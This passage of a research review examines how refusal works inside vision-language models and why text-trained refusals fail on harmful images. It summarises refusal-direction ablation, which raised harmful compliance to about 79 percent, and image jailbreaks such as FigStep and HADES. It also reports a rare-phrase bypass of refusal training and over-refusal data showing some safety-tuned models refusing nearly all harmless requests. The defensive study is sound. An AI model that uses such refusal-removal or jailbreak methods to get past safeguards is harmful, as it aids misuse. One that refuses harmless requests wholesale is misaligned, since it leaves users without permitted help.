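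## Internal studies of refusal

Researchers have mostly looked for the mechanisms of refusal in text models and then checked whether images activate them too. Evidence that text and images activate the same mechanisms would count against the channel explanation, while evidence that images activate them weakly or late would support the recoding explanation.

### The refusal direction

A model's internal state at a given token and layer can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends heavily on how far this point lies along one line. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the internal states for each group, using the tokens between the end of the request and the start of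 the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

- r = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for r. The researchers chose the one that controlled refusal best on a small validation set without changing much else. They then altered the model's internal state x in two ways, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1:

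- adding the direction: x′ = x + r
- removing the direction: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

If r̂ points along the first axis, for example, removing it turns the state (3, 4) into (0, 4).

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Building the removal into the weights of Qwen 7B raised the share of HarmBench requests it answered from 7.0 to 79.2 percent.

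Llama-2 7B went from 0 to 22.6 percent with its usual system prompt, but reached 79.9 percent without it. Evidently, something other than this direction can support refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, and some components of refusal remained after directions were removed. But steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal.

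### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction calculated from these two groups could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

The researchers read the model's internal states at two places. At the last token of the request itself, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model answered was usually closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, and the same request was closer to the harmless ones that the model answered.

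The researchers then tested whether the two signals had different effects. They gave the model a harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm and required the answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's internal states along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although the same push made the model refuse the request when the question was omitted.

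A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. When a model answers a harmful request shown in an image, it may have failed to represent the harm, as the recoding explanation suggests, or it may have represented the harm without refusing, perhaps because it treated the request as material to complete. Zhao and colleagues studied text models, so their results show only that both failures are possible.

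Later work suggests that the harm and refusal signals usually move together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used the same kind of readings. On a scale set by harmless prompts, the refusal reading was 6.3 to 8.3 standard deviations above zero for refused requests and 2.5 to 3.1 for answered ones. The harm reading followed the same pattern, so requests that the model answered also tended to register as less harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which covers 15 models, found that harm readings detected harmful requests no better than the models' own refusals did at the same false alarm rate. It also cites a finding by Ball and colleagues that effective attacks suppress the harm signal itself. Failures in which harm registers clearly but the model does not refuse may therefore be less common than failures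 in which the harm signal is also weak.

Some evidence, however, suggests that vision-language models don't simply mistake the harmful inputs they answer for harmless ones. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), harmful inputs that a model answered formed a separate group at layer 19 from both harmless inputs and refused ones. If the model had simply mistaken them for harmless inputs, they should have fallen among the harmless ones. But the separation could come from the format of the attacks, since an unusual layout or instruction would also set these inputs apart.

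### Photographs and their captions

Xu and colleagues made an early attempt to explain why refusals learned from text don't carry over to images. They collected 20,531 photographs showing pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns or knives, and asked models to describe the harmful content of either the photograph or its caption. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models avoided giving a harmful response, averaged over the seven subjects.

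| Vision-language model | Captions, original language model | Captions, vision-language model | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

The gap found for guns appeared in all seven subjects. Some of the photographs gave little reason to refuse, since describing a glass of beer, for example, does no obvious harm. Qwen-VL-Chat may also have been overcautious when it resisted 83 percent of the captions about alcohol. The difference between captions and photographs is still striking because the subject was the same.

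To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues used the logit lens to obtain each layer's probabilities for the next word. They then calculated how much each word gained from one layer to the next:

- gain at layer j = log(probability at layer j / probability at layer j − 1)

The researchers treated refusal as starting at the first layer where an apologetic word such as "sorry" had the largest gain in log probability of any word. A rise from 1 to 5 percent, for example, is a gain of log 5, or about 1.6. They used captions that the model had resisted, and instructed it to apologise if the input was toxic. That instruction made refusals easier to track, but refusal might start at different layers without it.

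The last token's attention to the harmful words in the caption peaked at about the same layers. Blocking this attention five layers at a time reduced the models' resistance to harmful captions most at the layers the researchers had identified. This is better evidence than the word probabilities alone, because it shows that the model needs information from the harmful words at that depth.

They then averaged the states over all the tokens of each photograph, did the same for its caption, and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. At the refusal layers, this similarity was well below CLIP's for the same pairs. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model's states for the photographs had diverged from the meaning of the captions at the layers where refusal depends on that meaning.

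CLIP is a poor comparison here, because it is trained to bring pictures and captions together, and cosines from different models' spaces may not be comparable. A further experiment tested the drift more directly. The researchers added the caption's average state to the state of every image token, again in five layers at a time. Resistance to the photographs rose, most of all at the refusal layers. But the added states came from a harmful caption and might have triggered refusal whatever the photograph showed. Adding the same states to a harmless photograph would have tested this.

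### Text-guided alignment

To correct the drift, Xu and colleagues trained a model to represent pictures more like their captions, without any examples of refusing pictures. They call the method text-guided alignment. For each training image, a model wrote a caption, and a search tool found a related text in a large collection. The image, the related text and an instruction then went into the model together, and training adjusted the image's states using this loss at every layer:

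- loss = −cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

Here I, C and R are the average states for the image, its caption and the related text. The loss falls as the image gets closer to the caption. The logarithm adds a larger penalty when the related text is closer to the caption than the image is, so matching the image to the related text isn't enough to keep the loss low. The full training objective also included the usual loss for predicting the answer.

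The resulting model resisted an average of 21.2 percent of the photographs, compared with 0.9 percent for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. That language model resisted 33.8 percent of the captions, so the method recovered well over half of its resistance without reducing general ability on standard vision tests. The resulting model still gave harmful descriptions of nearly four in five photographs.

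Part of the gain may have come from the related texts, since the collection that supplied them included 5,000 harmful ones and the model could receive one of these alongside a harmful photograph. Even without the related text, though, the trained model did better than LLaVA-1.5, so the texts can't explain all of the improvement.

These experiments used photographs of objects and scenes. Unlike a photograph of a gun, a pictured sentence has exact wording, and in some models the attention heads that read it overlap with those that copy typed text. Pictured text may therefore drift less than photographs do. Consistent with this, all ten of the newer models that Li and colleagues tested refused pictured words more often than harmful pictures.

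### Text and visual safety neurons

Li and colleagues looked for the individual neurons that produce refusals in those ten models, using "neuron" to mean one number that a layer computes. They started with 900 harmful and 900 safe typed requests, and kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the safe ones that it answered. A statistical screen reduced about a million neurons to some 2,000 whose activity differed between the two groups.

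A neuron can differ between the groups without causing refusals, so the researchers tested the leading candidates one by one. They replaced each neuron's value with its average for safe requests and measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would begin with a refusal. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if its effect clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons. Other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working, so the researchers silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice. The first round found only 38 to 78 percent of the final total.

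They found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model, less than 0.01 percent of all neurons. They then ran the same search on harmful pictures, mostly photographs, each paired with the neutral request from their matched comparison, and found between 0 and 9 visual safety neurons per model.

The table shows how silencing all the text neurons changed refusal rates, in percentage points. The typed requests came with various images or none, and the harmful pictures came with the neutral request.

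| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Change for typed requests | Change for harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | −25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | −13.6 |
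| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −24.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | +0.2 |

On average, refusals fell by 43 points for typed requests and 20 points for harmful pictures. Neurons that the researchers found using only typed text are thus partly responsible for refusing pictures, which the strict channel explanation does not predict. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, these neurons mattered more for pictures than for typed requests. The result for GLM is uninformative because that model refused few harmful pictures to begin with.

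Silencing the visual neurons hardly changed refusals of typed requests and had no consistent effect on refusals of harmful pictures, which rose by an average of 5 points, with changes ranging from a fall of 6.9 to a rise of 24.0. Li and colleagues conclude that text neurons form the dominant pathway for refusal, but the two sets of neurons differ greatly in size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they silenced 105 text neurons and only one visual neuron, so a larger effect for text is not surprising.

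Oddly, the search with pictures found very few neurons, even though the text neurons also affect the refusal of pictures. Each text neuron may fail the test individually because it contributes too little to that refusal, even though the neurons matter together. If so, pictures would activate the machinery for refusing text, but more weakly than text does, as the recoding explanation suggests.

In some models, silencing the neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" rather than changing the decision to refuse. Li and colleagues checked this on typed requests by dividing the fall in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, by the fall in stock phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly changed its wording, to 1.88 in GLM. The figures in the table come from GPT-4o's judgements, so a change in wording alone should not have affected them much.

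The most useful test for pictured text would be to silence the text neurons and show a harmful request in an image alongside the neutral request. The model should still refuse if the channel explanation is correct, but refuse less often if the mechanism is shared. Li and colleagues measured refusals in this condition with the neurons intact, but they do not report the effect of silencing them. Their average for typed requests includes cases with a pictured copy attached, but the typed request was also present in those cases.

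### How many directions does refusal need?

Li and colleagues also found the directions that best separate harmful inputs from safe ones at a given layer, and removed increasing numbers of them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions cut refusals by 5 points, and removing 50 cut them by 6. For images, removing five directions cut refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 cut them by 53. The researchers take this as evidence that safety for text occupies about five directions and safety for images at least 50.

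The effects measured on text are too small to support much. Removing 50 random directions cut refusals by 3 points, and removing the 50 chosen ones cut them by only 3 points more than that. Arditi and colleagues had removed a single direction from every layer of their text models and nearly eliminated refusal in several of them. Li and colleagues worked at one layer at a time, so other layers may have compensated. The effect might have stayed small and stopped growing only because their method missed most of the mechanism.

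Refusal of images is also less spread across directions than the conclusion suggests. Removing one direction cut image refusals by 30 points, more than half of the largest effect, while removing a random direction cut them by 5. Refusing images may depend on more directions than refusing text, but one direction seems to account for much of the effect in this model.

### A later and weaker refusal signal

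In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked signs of refusal through the layers of older vision-language models. They listed words common in refusals, applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt, and measured how closely each layer's top-ranked words matched the list. A high match meant that the model was tending towards refusal at that layer.

Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal, with or without a matching picture. Indirectly worded attacks produced a weaker signal that peaked later, and later still when the attacks included generated pictures. Jiang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the peak was late, and they attribute the delay to the extra work of turning an image into text-like information.

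The wording seems to matter more than the image, because a direct request with a picture showed no such suppression. This result supports the task explanation as much as the recoding explanation. The word list contains "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal" as well as "sorry", so the signal mixes recognising harm with refusing, two processes that Zhao and colleagues found to be separate.

The researchers used the signal to detect attacks, including *FigStep* requests presented as text and as images. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input produces a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

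| Model | Typed FigStep requests | Pictured FigStep requests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.866 | 0.764 |

The pictured requests were harder to detect in all three models, but much of the signal remained. Some of the gap came from using different harmless inputs for the typed and pictured requests. In a separate test that used the same harmless set for both, the scores were 0.925 for typed requests and 0.830 for pictured ones. The pictured requests also came with FigStep's completion task, which the typed ones did not, so the image, the task or both may have weakened the signal.

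### Steering images with a text direction

If images and text share a refusal mechanism, a refusal direction calculated from text should also work on images. D'Incà and colleagues tested this by calculating such directions from typed requests and using them to steer vision-language models while the models captioned safe and unsafe pictures. In most layers, steering raised refusals more for unsafe pictures than for safe ones.

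Steering also caused many false refusals. At layer 10 of a small Gemma-3 model, it made the model refuse 96.4 percent of the safe pictures. This happened because safe and unsafe images both shift this model towards refusal. The steering direction mostly picked up the presence of an image.

The researchers corrected for this with pictures of random colours, which contain nothing safe or unsafe. They subtracted the average state for these pictures from the state for each real picture. After this re-centring, the states for unsafe pictures moved towards those for typed requests that the model refused, and the states for safe pictures moved towards those for requests it answered. The final method measures each re-centred state along the text direction and steers only when the result points towards refusal. The table gives refusal rates (%) for captioning before and after steering.

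| Model | Safe pictures | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2 percent of the safe pictures. With it, a direction derived only from typed text could separate most unsafe pictures from safe ones, so the models must have represented harm in typed text and in pictures in partly similar ways. The method lowered Qwen3.5's score on a general test of image questions from 50.8 to 38.2 percent.

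The researchers also tested steering on HADES, a set of attacks that combine harmful pictures, written words and unsafe instructions. Steering raised InternVL3.5's refusal rate on these attacks from 16.7 to 88.3 percent, but the share of its answers that a separate model classified as safe rose only from 62.6 to 79.8 percent. The researchers counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so steering may have changed the wording of some answers that were already safe.

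Before steering, Gemma-3 refused only 0.1 percent of the safe pictures, although their states lay well along the refusal direction. A position that would signal refusal for typed text evidently doesn't do so for an image. The model may have learned to discount the part of that position that all images share, or other features may prevent the refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' blank-image study, too, the refusal signal at the last token of the prompt changed along with refusals in three of five models but not in the other two. Researchers therefore can't use a pictured request's raw position on a direction derived from text to measure how close the model is to refusing it.

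### Separate mechanisms or a weaker shared signal

These experiments weigh against the strict channel explanation. In several models from different families, silencing neurons found with typed text reduced refusals of pictures, and a direction derived from typed text separated unsafe pictures from safe ones. Neither would have happened if refusal depended on features that only typed tokens have.

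A weaker version of the channel explanation is still possible. After the text neurons were silenced, most of the models still refused most of the harmful pictures they had refused before. These remaining refusals could depend on cues that the models learned from images. They could also depend on shared neurons that the search missed, since many refusals of typed requests remained too.

The recoding explanation fits more of the results, including the drift in photographs, the weaker signal for pictured FigStep requests and the improvement after re-centring. Its main weakness is that most of the evidence comes from photographs rather than images of text, and the FigStep comparison changes the task as well as the form of the words. The re-centring result also suggests a more specific version of the explanation, in which an image carries a usable signal of harm but a large component common to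 all images hides it. Correcting for that component would help without making the model better at understanding pictures.

### Reading depth and refusal depth

Text in an image might also become usable only in layers too late to affect refusal. Researchers could test this by comparing the layers where a model starts to depend on the text in an image with the layers that determine whether it refuses. Both would have to be measured in the same model, because in the 13 text models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the most effective refusal direction came from between 26 and 78 percent of the way through the network, depending on the model.

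In the table, the reading layers come from Steinberg and Gal's work on photographs containing text. The refusal layers are those where Li and colleagues found that removing directions had the most effect, or where D'Incà and colleagues' initial steering test produced the most refusals of unsafe pictures. The last column gives the drop in refusals, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues presented a request as a picture instead of typing it.

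| Model | Reading layers | Refusal layers, removal | Refusal layer, steering | Drop in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8–15, 25–26 | 3 (text), 6 (pictures) | – | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17 | 12 (both) | 16 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2–3 (4B version) | – | 19 (8B version) | 3.1 (8B version) |

Qwen3-VL-2B fits the timing account best, because its refusal layers come before its reading layers and it has the largest drop in refusals. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two sets of layers are close together and the drop is small. In InternVL3.5, text in images seems to be available long before refusal. If its 4B and 8B versions work alike, late reading is therefore unlikely to explain its small drop.

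This comparison is an inference across studies. Measurements of each kind exist for both Qwen models, but they used different images and tasks, and the reading layers shift with the type of image. The layer where an intervention works best also may not be where the model decides whether to refuse. Removing five text directions at layer 3 of Qwen3-VL-2B cut refusals by only 7 points, so most of the decision probably happens elsewhere.

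Zhang and colleagues also ran their attention-blocking test on Qwen3-VL-8B, nine layers at a time. Blocking any of the first three groups of layers reduced the image's effect on refusals, but blocking the last nine layers made no clear difference. Information from an image can therefore influence refusal until roughly layer 27 of the model's 36. If the same is true of words shown in an image, those that become usable around layer 17 should still be able to influence refusal.

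## Training experiments

Typed safety data is cheap and plentiful, so developers would save a lot of work if training on more of it also taught models to refuse harmful requests in images. Two experiments with text-only training on LLaVA-1.5-7B gave nearly opposite results.

### Typed refusals and textual unlearning

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a text-only safety dataset and 5,000 ordinary examples. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 6.5 percent of plain typed harmful requests, and afterward it answered none. The attack success rate for *FigStep*'s requests, which are shown as text in images, fell from 90.4 to 87.0 percent.

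Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. Their loss has three parts:

- loss = −0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + KL(original model || trained model)

L is the negative log-probability of an answer, so it is large when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The first part has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The second part makes a refusal more likely. The third keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to what they were before training. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match.

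The text-only version used only typed examples. The researchers also tried training on images, using either FigStep or JailbreakV, a collection of attacks from eight sources. In all versions, they changed only the language model, not the vision encoder. The table gives attack success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns show results for image-based attacks. The researchers kept the miniJailbreakV examples out of the training data.

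| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning, typed text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Refusal tuning, FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Refusal tuning, JailbreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

LLaVA-1.6 showed the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that training on images brings no benefit over unlearning with text. But the typed dataset covered a wide range of harms, while FigStep has only 500 questions in a single format, so the datasets differed in breadth as well as modality. The researchers attribute the weaker results with images to poor coverage. With the broader JailbreakV images, even ordinary refusal tuning nearly matched textual unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. Typed text had a clearer advantage in training time, which was about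 2 hours instead of 14.

The contrast with Zong and colleagues' result is harder to explain. The datasets of typed text and the attacks were different, which may account for some of it. The scoring is not the reason. Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, and by a similar count, textual unlearning still cut attack success on Jailbreak in Pieces from 91.0 to 8.0 percent.

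The two methods also train different things. Refusal tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so it works only if the model recognises the request as harmful. Unlearning also makes the harmful answer less likely, and that answer is text whether the request was typed or shown in an image. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the unlearned model begins to comply with a request about an image, then declines mid-sentence. If unlearning works mainly by making harmful answers less likely, its success is weak evidence that the model recognises harm in images. Running both methods on the same typed data and testing them on FigStep would help settle this.

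It is also unclear how much over-refusal the unlearning caused. The model answered ordinary questions about images as accurately as before, but its answers to typed questions scored lower on a measure of human preference. The experiments did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a stricter model would be most likely to refuse wrongly.

### A phrase that refusal training missed

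In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) describe a case where text-only refusal training clearly failed to carry over in models that produce both images and text. In one experiment, they trained two such models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the faces accurately, but when asked in words about a person's hair or eye colour, they did little better than guessing. All of the training had changed the language model, so the same network could use what it had learned to draw the faces but not to describe them.

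The researchers then tested how this could affect safety, using pictures of feet as a stand-in for forbidden content. They first taught the model Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase very rare online. They then trained it, with text alone, to refuse requests that mentioned feet, including requests that deliberately misspelled the word. The model refused 89 percent of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24 percent of those that used the rare phrase. Refusal rates varied a lot between the three training runs, but the rare phrase led to fewer refusals in all of them.

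Unlike textual unlearning, this training did not make the unwanted output less likely. It taught the model to write a refusal after certain words, and when the researchers skipped the written reply and had the model start drawing, it could still draw feet. The model had also learned the rare phrase only by drawing, so it may not have linked the phrase to the word "feet", as it would need to for the refusal to extend to the phrase.

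The experiment is an imperfect guide to pictured text because both requests were typed and the output was an image. Also, a vision-language model that can transcribe a pictured request already links the picture to the typed words. The experiment does show that the effect of refusal training can be limited to wording close to that used in training, even when two expressions lead the same network to the same result.

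### Moving image embeddings closer to text

Another approach is to make image tokens more similar to text tokens inside the language model, so that its existing refusals apply to images too. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, first checked whether models with a larger modality gap were less safe. They measured the gap by comparing the average position and the spread of image and text tokens in each layer, adding up the differences and taking the logarithm.

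Across five models, the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts, each paired with a related photograph. When the researchers measured the gap earlier, at the end of pretraining, the correlation was 0.78. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual level, which requires about 0.88 with five models, and two of the five were versions of LLaVA-1.5.

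An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Yang and colleagues retrained models with an extra penalty during pretraining, when only the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model was changing:

- loss = captioning loss + α × average squared distance between image tokens and text tokens

The average is over all pairs of an image token and a token from its caption, and α keeps the penalty about as large as the captioning loss. The training required no safety examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training.

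| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with related photographs | 68.3 → 52.0 | 47.2 → 36.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, words | 30.4 → 25.9 | 26.6 → 24.7 |
| FigStep | 59.0 → 58.8 | 46.9 → 35.1 |

Safety improved most clearly for photographs. Results were mixed for text shown in images. On FigStep, the rate of unsafe answers barely changed for LLaVA-1.5 but fell by nearly 12 points for ShareGPT4V. LLaVA-1.5's language model gave unsafe answers to only 0.5 percent of the FigStep questions when they were typed, so nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's gap between typed questions and questions shown as images remained.

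The form of the penalty may explain why. An average squared distance of this kind can be split exactly into three parts:

- average squared distance = squared distance between the two averages + spread of the image tokens + spread of the text tokens

Suppose two text tokens lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and two image tokens lie at 10 and 12. The squared distances for the four pairings are 100, 64, 144 and 100, which average 102. That equals the squared distance between the text average and the image average, which is 100, plus the variance of each group, which is 1. Training can lower this sum by moving all the image tokens towards the text average or by moving them closer together. The penalty does not reward matching a pictured word with the same word typed, and only the captioning loss keeps different images apart.

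This would reduce the large component that all images share, which seemed to hide signs of harm in some steering experiments. But it would help little with exact wording, and moving the tokens closer together could make words harder to read. LLaVA-1.5's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, fell from 58.2 to 55.6 percent. Text-guided alignment, which matches each image with its own caption, is better suited to text in images.

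### Safety tuning on images

The more direct solution is to include images in refusal training. Zong and colleagues built the first public dataset for this, VLGuard, in 2024. It has 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful, from sources such as hateful memes, deceptive advertisements and photographs with private information. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers. Each safe image comes with one harmless instruction and one harmful one, so the model can't tell from the image alone whether to refuse, but each harmful image comes only with a refusal.

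After less than an hour of training on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep fell from 90.4 percent to zero. The training also seemed to carry over to new subjects. When the researchers left out all the privacy examples, the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test.

The first sign that safety training had made the model too strict came from typed questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The original model answered 91.2 percent of them. After training with VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6 percent, and adding the 5,000 ordinary examples brought this back to 80.8 percent. Ordinary examples without images worked just as well. Because all of these questions were typed, the test could not show whether the model had also become too strict about images.

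Later tests suggest that it can. *Safe in Its Own Words* reports how several kinds of safety training affected the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT. The benchmarks MMSafetyAware and MOSSBench include harmless requests with sensitive words or images, such as "Shoot!!" with a photograph of a basketball game. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training | FigStep attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused, MMSafetyAware | Harmless requests refused, MOSSBench |
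|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 45.1 | 16.3 |
| VLGuard | 0.0 | 99.8 | 86.7 |
| Think-in-Safety | 5.2 | 82.0 | 61.3 |
| MSR-Align | 12.3 | 73.9 | 45.3 |

A model that refuses 99.8 percent of harmless requests will resist almost any attack, so the perfect score on FigStep is weak evidence that VLGuard taught it to recognise harm in a new format. The blank-image study is consistent with this, since a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with VLGuard became stricter when any image was present. The amount of over-refusal probably depends on the model and on how many ordinary examples developers include, but LLaVA-CoT is not the only model affected. Rong and colleagues, cited by Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found that VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 21 to 95 percent.

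Two successors from 2025, Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align, train on written reasoning from stronger models. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark for everyday conversations, also tests both a training dataset with several images per request and SafeGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to build safety into a model's reasoning.

### Refusals in a form the training left out

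Models can also refuse harmful requests less often when the form of the answer changes. Some vision-language models can respond with the coordinates of a box around part of an image, which another program can use to click a button or guide a robot. Shayegani and colleagues wrote 15,401 harmful requests about images in two versions, one asking for an answer in words and one asking for a point or box. Across three sets of requests and five models, refusal rates averaged 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request asked for a point or box.

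The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with refusals in one form or both. The table gives refusal rates in percent. VLSU covers direct harm and resembles the training data. Asimov-2.0 covers harm in physical situations, and they kept it out of training.

| Refusals in training | Boxes, VLSU | Boxes, Asimov-2.0 | Words, VLSU | Words, Asimov-2.0 | Harmless requests, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
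| None | 9.7 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Words only | 1.8 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Boxes only | 94.2 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 84.8 | 55.0 |
| Both | 96.5 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 24.7 |

Refusals trained on requests for boxes carried over to requests for words, but training refusals only on requests for words lowered refusals for boxes. This is perhaps because the training data still included 1,548 ordinary examples in which the right answer was a box, which may have taught the model to always give a box when asked for one.

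Here only the requested answer changed, while the image and the harmful intent stayed the same, so this gap fits the task explanation better than the channel explanation. It also suggests that more examples of the form a model already refuses may do little for the other form, whereas examples of the neglected form can help with both. This is untested for typed and pictured requests. Training with both forms raised over-refusal from 15.3 to 24.7 percent, but not as far as VLGuard did.

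In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, refusal tuning on FigStep images hardly reduced the success of other image attacks. A low attack success rate on the format used in training therefore doesn't show that a model will resist attacks in other formats.

### Self-distillation

Some models solve far fewer problems when the problems are shown as images, partly because they reason less. Sun and colleagues used self-distillation to correct this, training each model on its own answers to text problems. They gave the model arithmetic problems as text from the training portion of GSM8K and kept the worked answers that reached the right result. They then turned the same problems into images and trained the model to give those answers when shown the images.

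Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictured GSM8K problems rose from 30.71 to 92.72 percent, while its accuracy on typed ones stayed at about 94 percent. In a version that trained the vision encoder as well as the language model, keeping wrong answers in the training data lowered the result by only 1.3 points, so the form of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than whether each example was right.

The 92.72 percent came from training the language model while leaving the vision encoder unchanged. Training only the vision encoder raised accuracy on pictured problems to 85.29 percent. Typed problems never pass through the encoder, so this training can't have taught the language model new arithmetic. It must have changed the encoder's output so that the language model applied arithmetic it had already learned. This is the best evidence so far that changing how pictured text enters the network can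 restore behaviour learned from typed text, although the behaviour tested was reasoning, not refusal.

The method also carried over to some other subjects. After training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on pictured questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 33.93 to 68.00 percent. But a smaller gap does not always mean a better model. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU, the gap on that test shrank from 7.43 to 0.47 points, mainly because the score on typed questions fell from 78.44 to 72.20 percent. The score on pictured ones rose by less than a point. The equivalent in safety training would be closing the gap by weakening refusals of typed requests.

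*Safe in Its Own Words* applies self-distillation to refusals by having LLaVA-CoT respond to the harmful training inputs themselves rather than to typed versions of them. The model often answered these inputs instead of refusing, so training on its unguided responses mostly preserved the problem. The researchers then added guidance in stages: a general safety instruction, an explanation of the harm to guide the model's reasoning, and finally separate guidance for the answer. They used this guidance only to produce training examples, so the trained model runs without it. For harmless inputs, they used the model's ordinary responses.

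| Source of the training answers | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| Model's own answers, unguided | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| With a safety instruction | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| With guided reasoning | 29.9 | 53.6 |
| With guided reasoning and guided answers | 1.7 | 57.5 |
| Stronger model (Think-in-Safety) | 2.8 | 82.0 |

The fully guided version was about as safe as Think-in-Safety, which used the same training inputs, but learning from its own answers led it to refuse far fewer of these harmless requests. The difference was smaller on MOSSBench, where the guided model refused 54.3 percent of harmless requests and the Think-in-Safety model refused 61.3 percent, both up from 16.3 percent before training.

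Shayegani and colleagues used self-distillation for the harmless half of their data. They asked each model harmless questions and kept only the answers that located the right object and were not refusals. These answers gave each model examples, in its own style, of when to comply.

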